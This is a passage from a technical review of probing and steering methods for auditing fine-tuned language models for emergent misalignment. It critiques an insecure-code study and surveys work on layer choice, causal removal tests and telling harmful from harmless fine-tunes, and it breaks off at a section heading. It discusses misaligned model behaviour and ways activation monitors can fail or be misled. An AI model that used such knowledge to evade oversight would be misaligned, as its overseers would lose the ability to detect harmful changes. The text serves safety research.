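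A threshold halfway between the two averages would be about 307 spreads from each in Gemma and about 48 in Qwen. But in a group of 115, no point can be more than about 15 spreads from its group's average, because a point that far out would itself widen the spread. If Syed calculated the effect sizes in the standard way from the same activations, the two groups can't have overlapped in either model. The single error probably comes from where the threshold was, for example at the edge of one group instead of in the gap. So 99.6% may slightly understate how well the direction separated these activations.

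The paper describes no held-out split for this figure. This would be a serious problem if the separation were modest, but it matters much less here because the separation is so large. Llama had the smallest effect size, 18.6, and its activations have 2,048 entries. In the worst case considered earlier, with independent entries and no pairing of prompts, noise alone would give an effect size of about √(2 × 2,048/115) ≈ 6.0. Under the same assumptions, removing the contribution of noise would still leave an effect size of about 17 on new prompts of the same kind, which is more than enough for near-perfect sorting.

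This argument depends on Syed having used a plain difference between averages, because other kinds of probe can produce an enormous effect size from noise alone. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) discusses directions along which the training data fall on just two points, one for each label. The spread within each group is then zero, even if the labels are random, so the effect size on the training data is infinite. Computing a plain mean difference involves no search for such a direction, so the effect size on noise stays in single figures.

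### The probe recognises the model, not the answer

Syed labelled each activation by the model it came from, regardless of what that model went on to write. All 115 activations from the fine-tuned Gemma are therefore labelled "misaligned", although it wrote no unrequested code on 72 of the 115 prompts.

The probe follows those labels almost perfectly, so it can't be a good detector of spillover. If an auditor used it to predict which of Gemma's replies would contain unrequested code, it would flag nearly every prompt and be right on about 37% of them. For Qwen it would be right on about 66%, because Qwen wrote unrequested code more often. To show that a direction can predict bad replies, a researcher would have to compare only the fine-tuned model's activations and check whether those that led to code scored higher than those that didn't.

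Cao and colleagues interpret this kind of subtraction more cautiously. They also computed the average difference between fine-tuned and base activations on identical prompts, but write that the subtraction "does not assume that the resulting activation direction is harmful". They test for harmfulness separately, by adding the direction to the base model and judging its replies. Syed also ran steering experiments and a control with models trained on secure code, and both are more direct evidence of what the direction represents than the 99.6% figure.

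### A larger effect size did not mean worse behaviour

The test on four insecure-code models found no evidence that checkpoints with larger effect sizes had changed more for the worse.

| Model | Separability | Effect size | Replies with unrequested code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 99.6% | 614.4 | 43 of 115 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.6% | 95.5 | 76 of 115 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 99.6% | 24.0 | 50 of 115 |
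| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.6% | 18.6 | 72 of 115 |

Gemma had by far the largest effect size and the least spillover. Llama had the smallest effect size and nearly as much spillover as Qwen. Elsewhere, the paper's text describes Gemma's effect size as lower, which contradicts the reported number. Even without Gemma, spillover doesn't consistently rise with effect size, since Llama has a smaller effect size than Ministral but more spillover.

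Gemma's effect size is 33 times Llama's, but that could reflect less variation from prompt to prompt rather than a larger shift in its activations. Only a larger shift would be evidence of how much the training had changed the model, and even a large shift might not be harmful. Separability can't be used to rank these models either, because it was the same for all four.

### Small models and one kind of training

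Syed lists the size of the models as a limitation. All four have between one and three billion parameters, and larger models may represent behaviour in more entangled ways. Size also affects whether insecure code causes emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They counted a model as consistently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure version in both training runs. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, met that standard.

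Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code task before any misalignment was detectable. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, and this may have happened with Syed's models.

Insecure-code training can make a small model more harmful. Cao and colleagues found that it raised the share of requests on one benchmark to which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave coherent, harmful replies from 0% to 11.5%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share fell from 2.2% to 0.6%. These tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, while Schreiber and Goldstein used neutral prompts to see whether it would volunteer something harmful, so the results don't contradict each other. The size of Syed's models and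 their spillover are therefore not enough to infer how harmful they had become.

The other main limitation Syed gives is that all the training data came from one domain. The results don't show whether a direction would separate the activations equally well after training on toxic content or on code with subtler vulnerabilities. Syed considers testing these cases a priority for future work but still describes within-model probing as ready for use in evaluating fine-tuned models, a recommendation that the separability figures alone can't justify.

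## What difference does it make to read the final layer?

The separability figures and effect sizes for the four insecure-code models come from the final layer, where Syed found the highest separability. Counting from zero, that is layer 27 in Qwen, layer 25 in Gemma and Ministral, and layer 15 in Llama.

The paper has no table of results for the other layers, so a reader can't tell whether they were worse, or by how much. If the one misclassified activation in each model was due to where the threshold was set, 99.6% was effectively the highest possible accuracy. Any other layer that fully separated the two sets would then have tied with the final one. Effect sizes by layer would be more informative, because the effect size can keep growing after the two sets stop overlapping.

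Ties are quite plausible. Chat prompts usually end with the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn. The activation at that marker may vary little between prompts in the early layers, so even a small shift from the adapter could separate the two sets completely.

### Why fine-tuning shows up late

The final layer is a natural place to look for signs of fine-tuning because the residual stream is a running total. If a token's starting vector is e and layer i adds u_i, the activation after k layers is h = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k.

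An adapter usually leaves e unchanged and alters what each layer adds, so the shift between the base model and its fine-tuned version after k layers is the sum of the first k changes. Part of each change comes from the adapter's weights in that layer, and part comes from the layer's response to an input that earlier layers have already shifted. If 28 layers each contributed a change of length 1, the total would have length 28 if the changes all pointed the same way, and about 5.3 (√28) if they were at right angles to each other. Changes can also cancel, so the shift doesn't necessarily grow with depth. Even if it does grow, the effect size may not, because the differences between prompts also tend to grow with depth.

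Nabi measured this kind of growth in the 28-layer model from the experiment on reasoning problems and factual questions by comparing it with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. Drift, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same prompt, rose from 0.013 at layer 1 to 0.511 at layer 28. But the mean-difference direction already separated reasoning problems from factual questions with a perfect AUROC by about layer 18, so the layers that had changed most weren't needed for this.

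### Reading a direction as a list of tokens

After the final layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. If r is the size of the activation h, and u is a token's row (with the fixed weights of the rescaling included), the token's score is u·h/r. Adding a direction v raises that score by about u·v/r if v is too small to change r much. A researcher can therefore multiply v by the output matrix and sort the tokens by the result to see which ones v makes more or less likely. This technique is called the logit lens.

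Suppose v = (1, 3), as in the earlier example, and r = 1. The token "import" has the row (0.2, 0.5) and "The" has the row (0.3, −0.4). Adding v raises the score of "import" by 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 and lowers the score of "The" by 0.9. Subtracting v does the opposite, so the score of "import" falls by 2.6 relative to that of "The". Scores are logarithmic, so the odds of "import" against "The" fall by a factor of e^2.6, or about 13.

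At the last prompt token, these scores determine how likely each token is to open the reply. The insecure-code training answers were code, so training probably made openings such as "import" more likely. If so, the average final-layer activation must have moved in a direction that favours those tokens, and part of what the probe detects there could be a habit of opening with code. Syed's control trained on secure code is relevant to this possibility. Multiplying v by the output matrix would be a more direct check, but the paper doesn't report one.

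The opening word of a model's answer can have a large effect on its accuracy. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths when added at the final layer. The output matrix linked the vector most closely to the token "To". Putting "To" at the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The link was weaker in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the vector mainly promoted "Step".

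### An edit at the final layer acts through the next token

Within each layer, a step called attention lets a token's activation draw on those of earlier tokens. If a researcher edits a middle layer at the last prompt token, the remaining layers process the edit, and later tokens can draw on the altered activations. An edit made after the final layer directly changes only the scores for the first token of the reply, because no attention step remains to carry it to other tokens. The model then produces the second token using stored values from the prompt, which the edit did not change, and the first token.

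The chance that a steered reply contains code is therefore a weighted average:

P(code) = Σ q(t) × s(t)

q(t) is the probability that the reply opens with token t, and s(t) is the probability that a reply with that opening contains code. This kind of edit can change q but not s.

Steering that changes only the first token can still greatly reduce the share of replies that contain code. For example, a model might open 70% of its replies with a code marker and always include code in those, while a fifth of its other replies contain code later on. The overall share is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76%. If steering cuts the code openings to 10%, the share falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, although the model's behaviour after the first token is unchanged.

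This may describe the four-model study, but the wording there is ambiguous. Syed subtracts multiples of v from the fine-tuned models and adds them to the base models, then notes "(final prefill token only)", meaning the last token of the prompt. The note directly follows the words about base models, so it may not cover the fine-tuned ones. If it does, the whole reduction in spillover, between 21 and 51 replies out of 115, came from changing the first token of each reply.

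If Syed instead edited the fine-tuned models at every generated token, each edit shifted the next-token scores. This could also suppress code later in the reply, but it still wouldn't change how the layers process the prompt. In either case, final-layer steering is weak evidence that v captures whatever makes the model misbehave, since a direction that only made code tokens less likely could have a similar effect.

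In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how strict the first-token limit is. Their models chose among 15 tools, such as a weather service, by writing the tool's name. The researchers steered the models from one tool to another with a single edit at the last prompt token, using the difference between the two tools' average final-layer activations.

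Four of the tool names began with "get". Steering could make a model write "get", but it couldn't control the rest of the name. This ruled out all 12 switches from one "get" tool to another. From each of the other 11 tools, steering could reach at most one of the four, which ruled out 33 more. That left 165 of the 210 possible switches. Steering produced 161 to 163 of these in the three strongest models, and no more than 165 in any model.

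In a version of the test where every tool name began differently, Wu and colleagues also removed the part of each direction that lay along the output directions for the 15 names. At the final layer, at most 2 of the 210 switches still worked. At middle layers, 92 to 100% still worked. They chose those layers because steering there had the largest advantage over raising a name's score. The middle-layer directions therefore contained information about the choice of tool beyond a preference for certain tokens.

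Some researchers screen out late directions for this reason. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) excludes candidates that are too close to the output directions, because such a direction could stop a model from refusing just by blocking words such as "I" or "As". *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a similar procedure and discards every candidate from the last 20% of layers. That rule would have excluded all four of Syed's directions.

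### The case for middle layers

Probes seem to identify harmful answers best somewhat before the final layer. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on six kinds of harmful data. For each fine-tuned model, they trained probes to distinguish its harmful answers from its harmless ones and tested them on held-out answers. AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.95, peaking around layers 32 to 48 of 64 and declining slightly towards the end. They sampled only every eighth layer, so the exact peak is uncertain.

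These probes had a harder task than Syed's, because both kinds of answer came from the same weights. They also used activations averaged over the whole answer instead of activations at the last prompt token. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a middle layer would have been better for Syed's task.

The best depth also depends on what the probe is trained to detect. Weckauff and colleagues trained a second set of probes on whether a model described itself as misaligned, and these had an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. This is probably because the models' self-descriptions often included the label outright, for example as a rating, so a probe could detect it from the words.

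Haseeb and Tahir measured the shift towards their answer-based direction at the last prompt token in all 36 layers. For the models trained on bad medical and financial advice, the shift was largest at layer 23. In the medical model, it fell from 0.076 at that layer to 0.033 at layer 27. For the model trained on reckless sports advice, the shift was largest at the final layer, but only slightly, at 0.0732 compared with 0.0731 at layer 23.

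That difference is far too small to matter with only ten test prompts, but it shows that the final layer isn't always a poor choice. Haseeb and Tahir used layer 23 for all three models. They caution that although they can trace the direction at this layer, the misalignment doesn't necessarily begin there.

Studies of other concepts mostly favour layers between the middle and the end, without agreeing on one depth:

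- *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on a multilingual collection of text tasks. Activations from inside an intermediate layer beat the final layer's output in every model, and the paper recommends about 60% of the model's depth as a fixed choice.
- *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) used probes to detect false answers from three Qwen models. The median best layer was 7 to 11 layers before the end, or 68 to 89% of the way through the model.
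- *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) probed for whether a maths problem has a solution. Performance usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, then levelled off or fell slightly.
- *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) found the best layers about 13 to 15 from the end on three question-answering datasets, and no single layer was best on all of them.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematical arguments for why concepts should correspond to directions apply only to the final layer, because they rely on its direct link to the output matrix. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest directions in intermediate layers, and the survey lists the reason as an open problem. One possible reason is that the last few layers mostly prepare the next token, so information that doesn't affect that token becomes less prominent.

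The best layer also depends on the kind of probe. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of conflicting instructions, the plain mean difference did best at layer 14 of a 32-layer Llama model, logistic regression at layer 20 and the covariance-corrected direction at layer 26. An auditor therefore can't safely take the best layer from a study that used a different kind of probe.

### The best layer to read may be a poor one to steer

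Syed chose the layer with the highest separability and then steered there. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested that way of choosing a layer in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using three models that handle text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions and steered the models towards those emotions. The best layer for the probe was 29% of the way through one model, 81% through another and 100% through the third. The best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%.

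The third model was a 28-layer Qwen, and its most readable layer was the last one, as in Syed's Qwen. Steering towards joy at that layer raised a joy score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same increase as steering in a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15. Wang and colleagues emphasise a 26-fold gap, but that compares steering at one layer with steering at four layers at once. The single-layer comparison gives about a sevenfold difference, and even that is uncertain because the test used only 30 prompts. A larger test across all 28 layers also found that joy steering worked best at layer 18 and had almost no effect in the last few layers.

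Final-layer steering had a clear effect in Syed's experiment and almost none in this one, possibly because the behaviours differ. A reply that opens with a code marker will nearly always contain code, so changing one token can change the outcome. Joyful tone depends on word choices throughout a reply, which can open in many ways. The two studies also scaled their edits differently, so steering strength could be part of the reason.

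Harmful advice is probably more like joy than code in this respect, because a reply that recommends a hitman and one that recommends a marriage counsellor can both begin with "You could". If so, an edit that works only through the first token would do little to prevent harmful advice, even if it greatly reduced code spillover.

### Choosing a layer for an audit

The best layer depends on whether the auditor wants to detect a changed model, predict a harmful answer or change the model's behaviour.

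A late layer is a reasonable default for detecting a change, because the shift there includes contributions from all earlier layers. If the auditor needs to know whether the change was harmful, the layer with the largest shift may be the wrong one, since harmless changes accumulate too. The auditor would do better to choose the layer where a known harmful fine-tune differs most from its matched benign control.

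To predict or judge individual answers, an auditor should start with the layers between the middle of the model and about 80% of its depth, roughly layers 14 to 22 in a 28-layer model. Choosing among these layers requires answers labelled as harmful or harmless.

For an intervention, the auditor should choose the layer by steering at several depths and checking the replies, rather than by how well each layer separates the classes. The auditor can then compare steering with directly lowering the scores of the tokens that v promotes. If lowering the scores changes the replies just as much, the steering result is no evidence that v captures anything beyond a preference for those tokens.

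## Does the direction drive the behaviour or only accompany it?

A direction can separate two sets of activations without affecting what the model writes. There are three separate claims to test:

- The direction *detects* a behaviour if the score v·h tends to be higher when the behaviour is about to occur.
- It *steers* the behaviour if replacing h with h + αv makes the behaviour more or less common. The number α sets the size and sign of the push.
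- It *silences* the behaviour if projecting it out makes the behaviour stop. The formula is h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1.

None of these implies the next. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the sum of two internal numbers, a and b, exceeds 1. A third number, c, rises and falls with b, but no later layer uses it. Before a typical bad reply, a is 0.1 and b is 1.5.

An auditor could detect the misbehaviour from c, but changing c would not affect it. Lowering a by 1 brings the total down to 0.6 and stops the misbehaviour, so a steers it. But removing a, by setting it to zero, leaves a total of 1.5, and the misbehaviour continues. Lowering a by 1 worked only because it took a to −0.9, far outside its usual range, which offset enough of b to stop the misbehaviour.

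### Good detectors that steer badly

*Representation Without Control*, a 2026 study of readout and steering, uses "epiphenomenal" for signals like c, which are present in the activations but don't affect the output. A direction can also affect the output in an unhelpful way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. The mean-difference direction separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

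Pushing along this direction made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, instead of admitting that it had never heard of Norlandia. A different direction, built from the output matrix to favour words such as "No" and "cannot", steered refusals better but was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

Galeone and colleagues found one behaviour that a single direction could both detect and change. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in a code fence, the marker that sets off a block of code. They subtracted the output-matrix row for the fence from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished fenced from unfenced cases, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every test reply. None of 100 random directions did so. Unrequested code may be closer to this case than to invented facts, because it too can depend on whether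 a reply opens with a code marker.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering in their study of conflicting instructions. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 13.2% of usable replies. Adding the covariance-corrected direction, which separated the activations best, raised the rate to only 15.6% and caused some refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

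They counted only usable replies because steering can break a model in ways that look like success. In one setting, 27.6% of all replies appeared to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops.

Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose examples were better separated along the mean-difference direction. An auditor can reasonably use separation to choose which directions to try, but still has to test whether steering along them changes the behaviour.

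### Steering the four insecure-code models

Syed subtracted v from the activations of each fine-tuned model and added it to those of each base model, at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 times v's length. The table shows how many of 115 replies contained unrequested code at whichever strength had the largest effect.

| Model | Fine-tuned | With v subtracted | Change | Base | With v added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
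| Qwen | 70 | 32 | −38 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama | 83 | 32 | −51 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma | 49 | 28 | −21 | 4 | 4 |
| Ministral | 55 | 17 | −38 | 4 | 4 |

Syed calls a direction causal if subtracting it prevents at least two of these replies without making the output incoherent. That threshold is too low, since the unsteered counts differed by as many as 11 replies between two runs of the same model. But the reductions of 21 to 51 replies are too large for that variation to explain.

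Spillover fell steadily as the strength of the subtraction increased, which suggests that subtracting all of v worked best. These results are less surprising given that full subtraction returns the fine-tuned model's average activation to the base model's. This comes close to undoing the average effect of fine-tuning at that layer and position, so it would probably weaken any habit the training had taught, harmful or not.

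The edit also only partly undid the effect of fine-tuning. Between 17 and 32 replies still contained unrequested code, compared with 4 for each base model. Either v misses part of what fine-tuning changed, or an edit at the final layer comes too late to reverse it.

Adding v to the base models had almost no effect, except in Qwen. Syed takes this asymmetry as a sign that v marks a shift caused by fine-tuning, rather than a general concept that any model could be pushed towards. A simpler explanation may be that the base models received a much weaker intervention. The paper's wording is consistent with Syed editing the base models only at the last prompt token but the fine-tuned models at every generated token.

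The effect carried over to the 12 prompts that Syed had left out when calculating v. Steering reduced the number of replies with unrequested code from 9 to 3 in Qwen, 7 to 1 in Llama, 5 to 1 in Gemma and 3 to 0 in Ministral. Syed had chosen the steering strengths beforehand, so these results don't come from picking the best of several attempts.

### Would any push have worked?

A large enough push in any direction might suppress code simply by disrupting the model. Syed therefore repeated the subtraction with three control vectors of the same length as v: one in a random direction, one at right angles to v, and the mean-difference direction from a different layer. The direction v counted as specific only if each control produced less than half the reduction that v did.

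Under this rule, Llama could have passed a control that prevented 25 replies, because v prevented 51. The results were much clearer than the rule required. Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed all three controls, and Syed reports that random directions and directions at right angles to v changed the count by at most 2 replies.

Gemma passed the right-angled and wrong-layer controls. It failed the random control with the default seed (the number that determines which random direction the software draws) but passed with three other seeds. A failure means that the random direction prevented at least 11 replies, more than half of the 21 that v prevented. Some of this could be chance variation in the replies, since Gemma's unsteered count changed by 6 between runs.

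Random directions and directions at right angles to v are also nearly the same control, because in a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with v. Testing more random directions would have been more informative. Galeone and colleagues used 100, which is enough to show how often a push in a random direction succeeds.

These controls make it unlikely that v works merely by disturbing the model, at least in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. They don't show whether v is a direction for misbehaviour or one that makes code tokens more likely, because either could have a stronger effect than a random direction.

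### Why removal is a separate test

Syed advises auditors to check whether ablating v suppresses spillover, but in the experiments Syed subtracts v instead of projecting it out. Subtracting v can change the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use v to produce that behaviour.

Very different directions can steer the same behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions for traits such as "evil" at many points in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model. The earliest usable directions, taken 0.22% of the way through pretraining, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model. Adding a vector of length 10 along such an early direction moves an activation about 3 units along the final one, which may be enough to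 change the behaviour. Braun similarly found that seven prompt formats produced different directions that steered about equally well.

In April 2026 an independent researcher proposed projecting out the mean-difference direction as a "necessity check" and tried it on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This reduced both behaviours in Llama-3. In Gemma-2, the direction detected refusal and could steer it, but projecting it out raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Projecting it out also failed to suppress refusal in Mistral-7B, but the reported AUROC there was 0.49, about chance, so the direction may also have failed to detect refusal.

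The proposed explanation is that activations vary more in some directions than in others, which Fisher's method corrects for. For example, if refused prompts also tend to be more formal, the mean difference mixes formality with whatever causes refusal, and projecting out that direction may remove mostly formality. To check for this, the researcher partially whitened the data by removing the largest source of variation within the groups, then recomputed the direction and compared it with the original.

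The cosine similarity between the plain and whitened directions was at least 0.92 in Llama-3, 0.54 in Gemma-2 and 0.12 in Mistral. Projecting out Gemma-2's whitened direction cut refusals by 17 points. The researcher suggests using the plain direction when the similarity is 0.80 or more and the whitened one otherwise, then running a removal test in either case. That cutoff came from the same data it was meant to explain, and the work is one person's study of two behaviours, neither of which came from harmful fine-tuning. The similarity check is therefore more useful as a warning than as a rule for auditing insecure-code models.

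If removing a direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, that doesn't prove the direction is irrelevant, because later layers can rebuild what the edit took out. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that controlled whether a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote in English or Chinese. Pushing along it at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push in a random direction. Removing it at an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese in Chinese replies close to its usual 89%, but removing it at layer 24 cut the share to 17.6%.

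### A direction that passes all three tests

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, dealt with the rebuilding problem by removing a direction at every layer. The paper studied a harmless behaviour, in which Llama-3.3-70B replied to 42 of 100 slightly awkward requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali computed the mean difference between the two kinds of prompt on 50 of the requests, using layer 40 of 80 and the last prompt token, and tested it on the other 50.

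The direction detected the behaviour on the held-out requests, with an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.89 depending on which half served as the test set. Steering along the direction also changed the behaviour. The model asked a clarifying question 40% of the time without steering, 0% with the strongest push away from the behaviour and 86% with the strongest push towards it. Those pushes were drastic, about as long as the activations themselves, but the replies stayed fluent.

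Projecting the direction out at all 80 layers reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 questions, even though it changed the wording of at least 42 of the 50 replies in each half.

This is much stronger evidence than the 99.6% separation in the insecure-code models. Both groups of activations came from the same weights, and each label described what the model went on to do. Jalal-Kamali also used the direction to predict, increase and reduce the behaviour on requests that played no part in computing it. But the model still asked some clarifying questions after the direction was removed, so even this direction doesn't account for all of the behaviour.

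### Causes of broad misalignment in larger models

The best evidence on whether these directions drive emergent misalignment comes from larger models than those in the insecure-code study, and from prose answers instead of code counts. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, projecting out the reckless-versus-cautious directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

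The random set probably made up a much smaller share of each activation, so removing it may have disrupted the model less. Nadaf acknowledges that the study has no control that removes a similar share. The model also failed to learn the narrow task, so the projection may have removed its ability to represent any bad character, rather than misalignment in particular.

Nadaf then added the same directions to the original model, which had never been fine-tuned on harmful data. As the dose increased, misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of replies remained coherent. Random vectors of the same size produced no misalignment. Adding the directions could therefore make the model broadly misaligned without changing its weights. For an auditor, this means directions computed before fine-tuning can be relevant to its effects.

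Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned worked much less well, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%). The rest may have come from other mechanisms in the model, or the edit may have been too weak. If other mechanisms contribute, a detector that uses only these directions could miss some harmful behaviour.

According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues had more success in earlier work with a single mean-difference direction. Projecting it out at every layer reduced one fine-tuned model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, while projecting it out at only one layer reduced the rate to 4%. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, obtained a smaller reduction in a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own direction cut the rate from 4.48% to 1.30%.

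Subtracting a direction and projecting it out can have opposite effects. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute this to training compensating for the constant push, whereas projecting out the direction leaves nothing along it to restore. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

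### Edits to weights and attention heads

An auditor who finds a bad direction might want to delete it permanently from the weights. Nadaf tried three such edits on models that were already misaligned, and none removed the tendency. One edit subtracted the part of the weight change that matched the reckless-speaker directions. That part was only 0.3% of the whole change, so its small effect is unsurprising.

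Another edit changed the weights so that the layers could no longer write along these directions. To test whether this had removed the tendency or only hidden it, Nadaf measured how large an injection was needed to bring it back. The edited model needed no larger an injection than the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, they lay about 97% inside the space that the edit was meant to clear.

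All three edits used the same method to convert the directions into weight changes, so a different method might succeed. Nadaf also assessed the edits only by the probabilities the model assigned to prepared answers, and didn't judge new answers. Still, if a contractor deletes a direction from a model's weights, an auditor shouldn't assume that this has repaired the model.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the model that produce the misaligned direction. Each attention step consists of several heads, which write their results into the residual stream. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how far this moved the activation towards their answer-based direction. They picked the five heads with the largest effect in each of the three fine-tuned models, and three heads were in the top five for all three models.

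They then replaced the outputs of those five heads with the base model's while the fine-tuned models generated answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Five selected heads | Random heads, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% misaligned | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% misaligned | 12.5% | 55.3% |
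| Reckless sports advice | 41.7% misaligned | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, the selected heads beat all ten random sets, and the answers were no less coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact rates could easily change with other questions.

The head-replacement result shows that the direction helped Haseeb and Tahir find components that contribute to misaligned answers. It doesn't show that the direction itself causes those answers, because replacing a head changes the head's whole output, including whatever lies outside the direction. Adding the direction at layer 23 did increase misaligned answers, for example from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. Haseeb and Tahir didn't project the direction out or test it as a detector on new fine-tuned models.

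### What a detector loses if it isn't causal

A detector can work without measuring the cause of a behaviour. If every harmful fine-tune also made a model terse, an auditor could find harmful models by measuring terseness, even though making them wordier wouldn't make them safe. A detector can therefore still be useful despite the failed steering and removal tests. But if its signal only accompanies the behaviour, it works only while the two occur together. New prompts or a different training set can separate them, and the detector may then give wrong answers with no indication that they are wrong.

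The clarifying-question study shows that a probe can get much of its accuracy from the prompts. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on the activations of a separate 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had written none of the replies. This probe predicted the large model's behaviour with 72% balanced accuracy, against 87% for a probe on the large model itself. Ambiguous requests make clarifying questions more likely, and a small model can also represent that ambiguity. If someone retrained the large model never to ask such questions, a probe that relied on ambiguity would still predict them. A forum post, *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, describes a similar case, in which an accurate probe for whether a model believed it was being monitored turned out to track the text of the prompt.

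A direction that passes a causal test can still be an unreliable detector. Li and colleagues reworded the usual eight questions or added random tokens to the end, then checked whether a misalignment direction could predict how harmful the new answers would be. Across six comparisons in three fine-tuned models, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 and was below 0.25 in four. A direction they had fitted to predict harmfulness scores did better in all six, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75.

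An auditor who only wants to predict bad answers is therefore likely to do better by fitting a probe to labelled answers than by choosing the direction that steers best. A removal test is still worth running, because a direction the model uses to produce the behaviour is more likely to keep tracking it when the prompts change. Nobody has yet shown that the four insecure-code models use v in this way.

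## Can a probe tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning?

A direction is useful for an audit only if it distinguishes harmful from harmless fine-tuning, whether or not it drives the behaviour. Comparing a base model with a harmful adapter can't show this, because almost any training shifts the average activation. The decisive test is to fix a direction and a threshold using known cases, then apply them to a harmless fine-tune.

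Suppose a base model's activations average (0, 0), those of an insecure-code fine-tune average (4, 3), and those of a secure-code fine-tune average (4, 0). The first entry reflects learning to write code, and the second reflects learning to write it insecurely. The mean-difference direction from base to insecure is (4, 3). The base average scores 0 on this direction and the insecure average scores 25, so the midpoint threshold is 12.5. The secure-code average scores 4 × 4 = 16, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags a harmless model.

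Subtracting the secure average from the insecure one gives (0, 3) instead. The insecure average scores 9 along this direction, while the base and secure averages both score 0. Subtracting the benign control cancels what the two kinds of training have in common.

### Harmless training leaves traces too

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides the best evidence that harmless fine-tunes have directions of their own. Only six of its 33 fine-tuned models had learned harmful advice.

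The researchers gave an AI agent information derived from the activation differences on unrelated text and let it ask the base and fine-tuned models five questions. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation information did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The topic of the training was easier to detect than its harmfulness. For the six harmful-advice models, the agent could pass by naming the topic, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. When it had only the activation information and could not ask questions, it reliably detected harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six.

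These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share an element, a model can improve its predictions by always representing that element, even on unrelated text. Mixing one part ordinary web text with ten parts training data made the traces much weaker. With equal parts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the aim. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

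Harmful examples in a varied dataset might therefore leave a weaker trace than a narrow, harmless fine-tune does. A probe might still detect a trace that is too weak to interpret, but it would have less signal to use.

### The secure-code control

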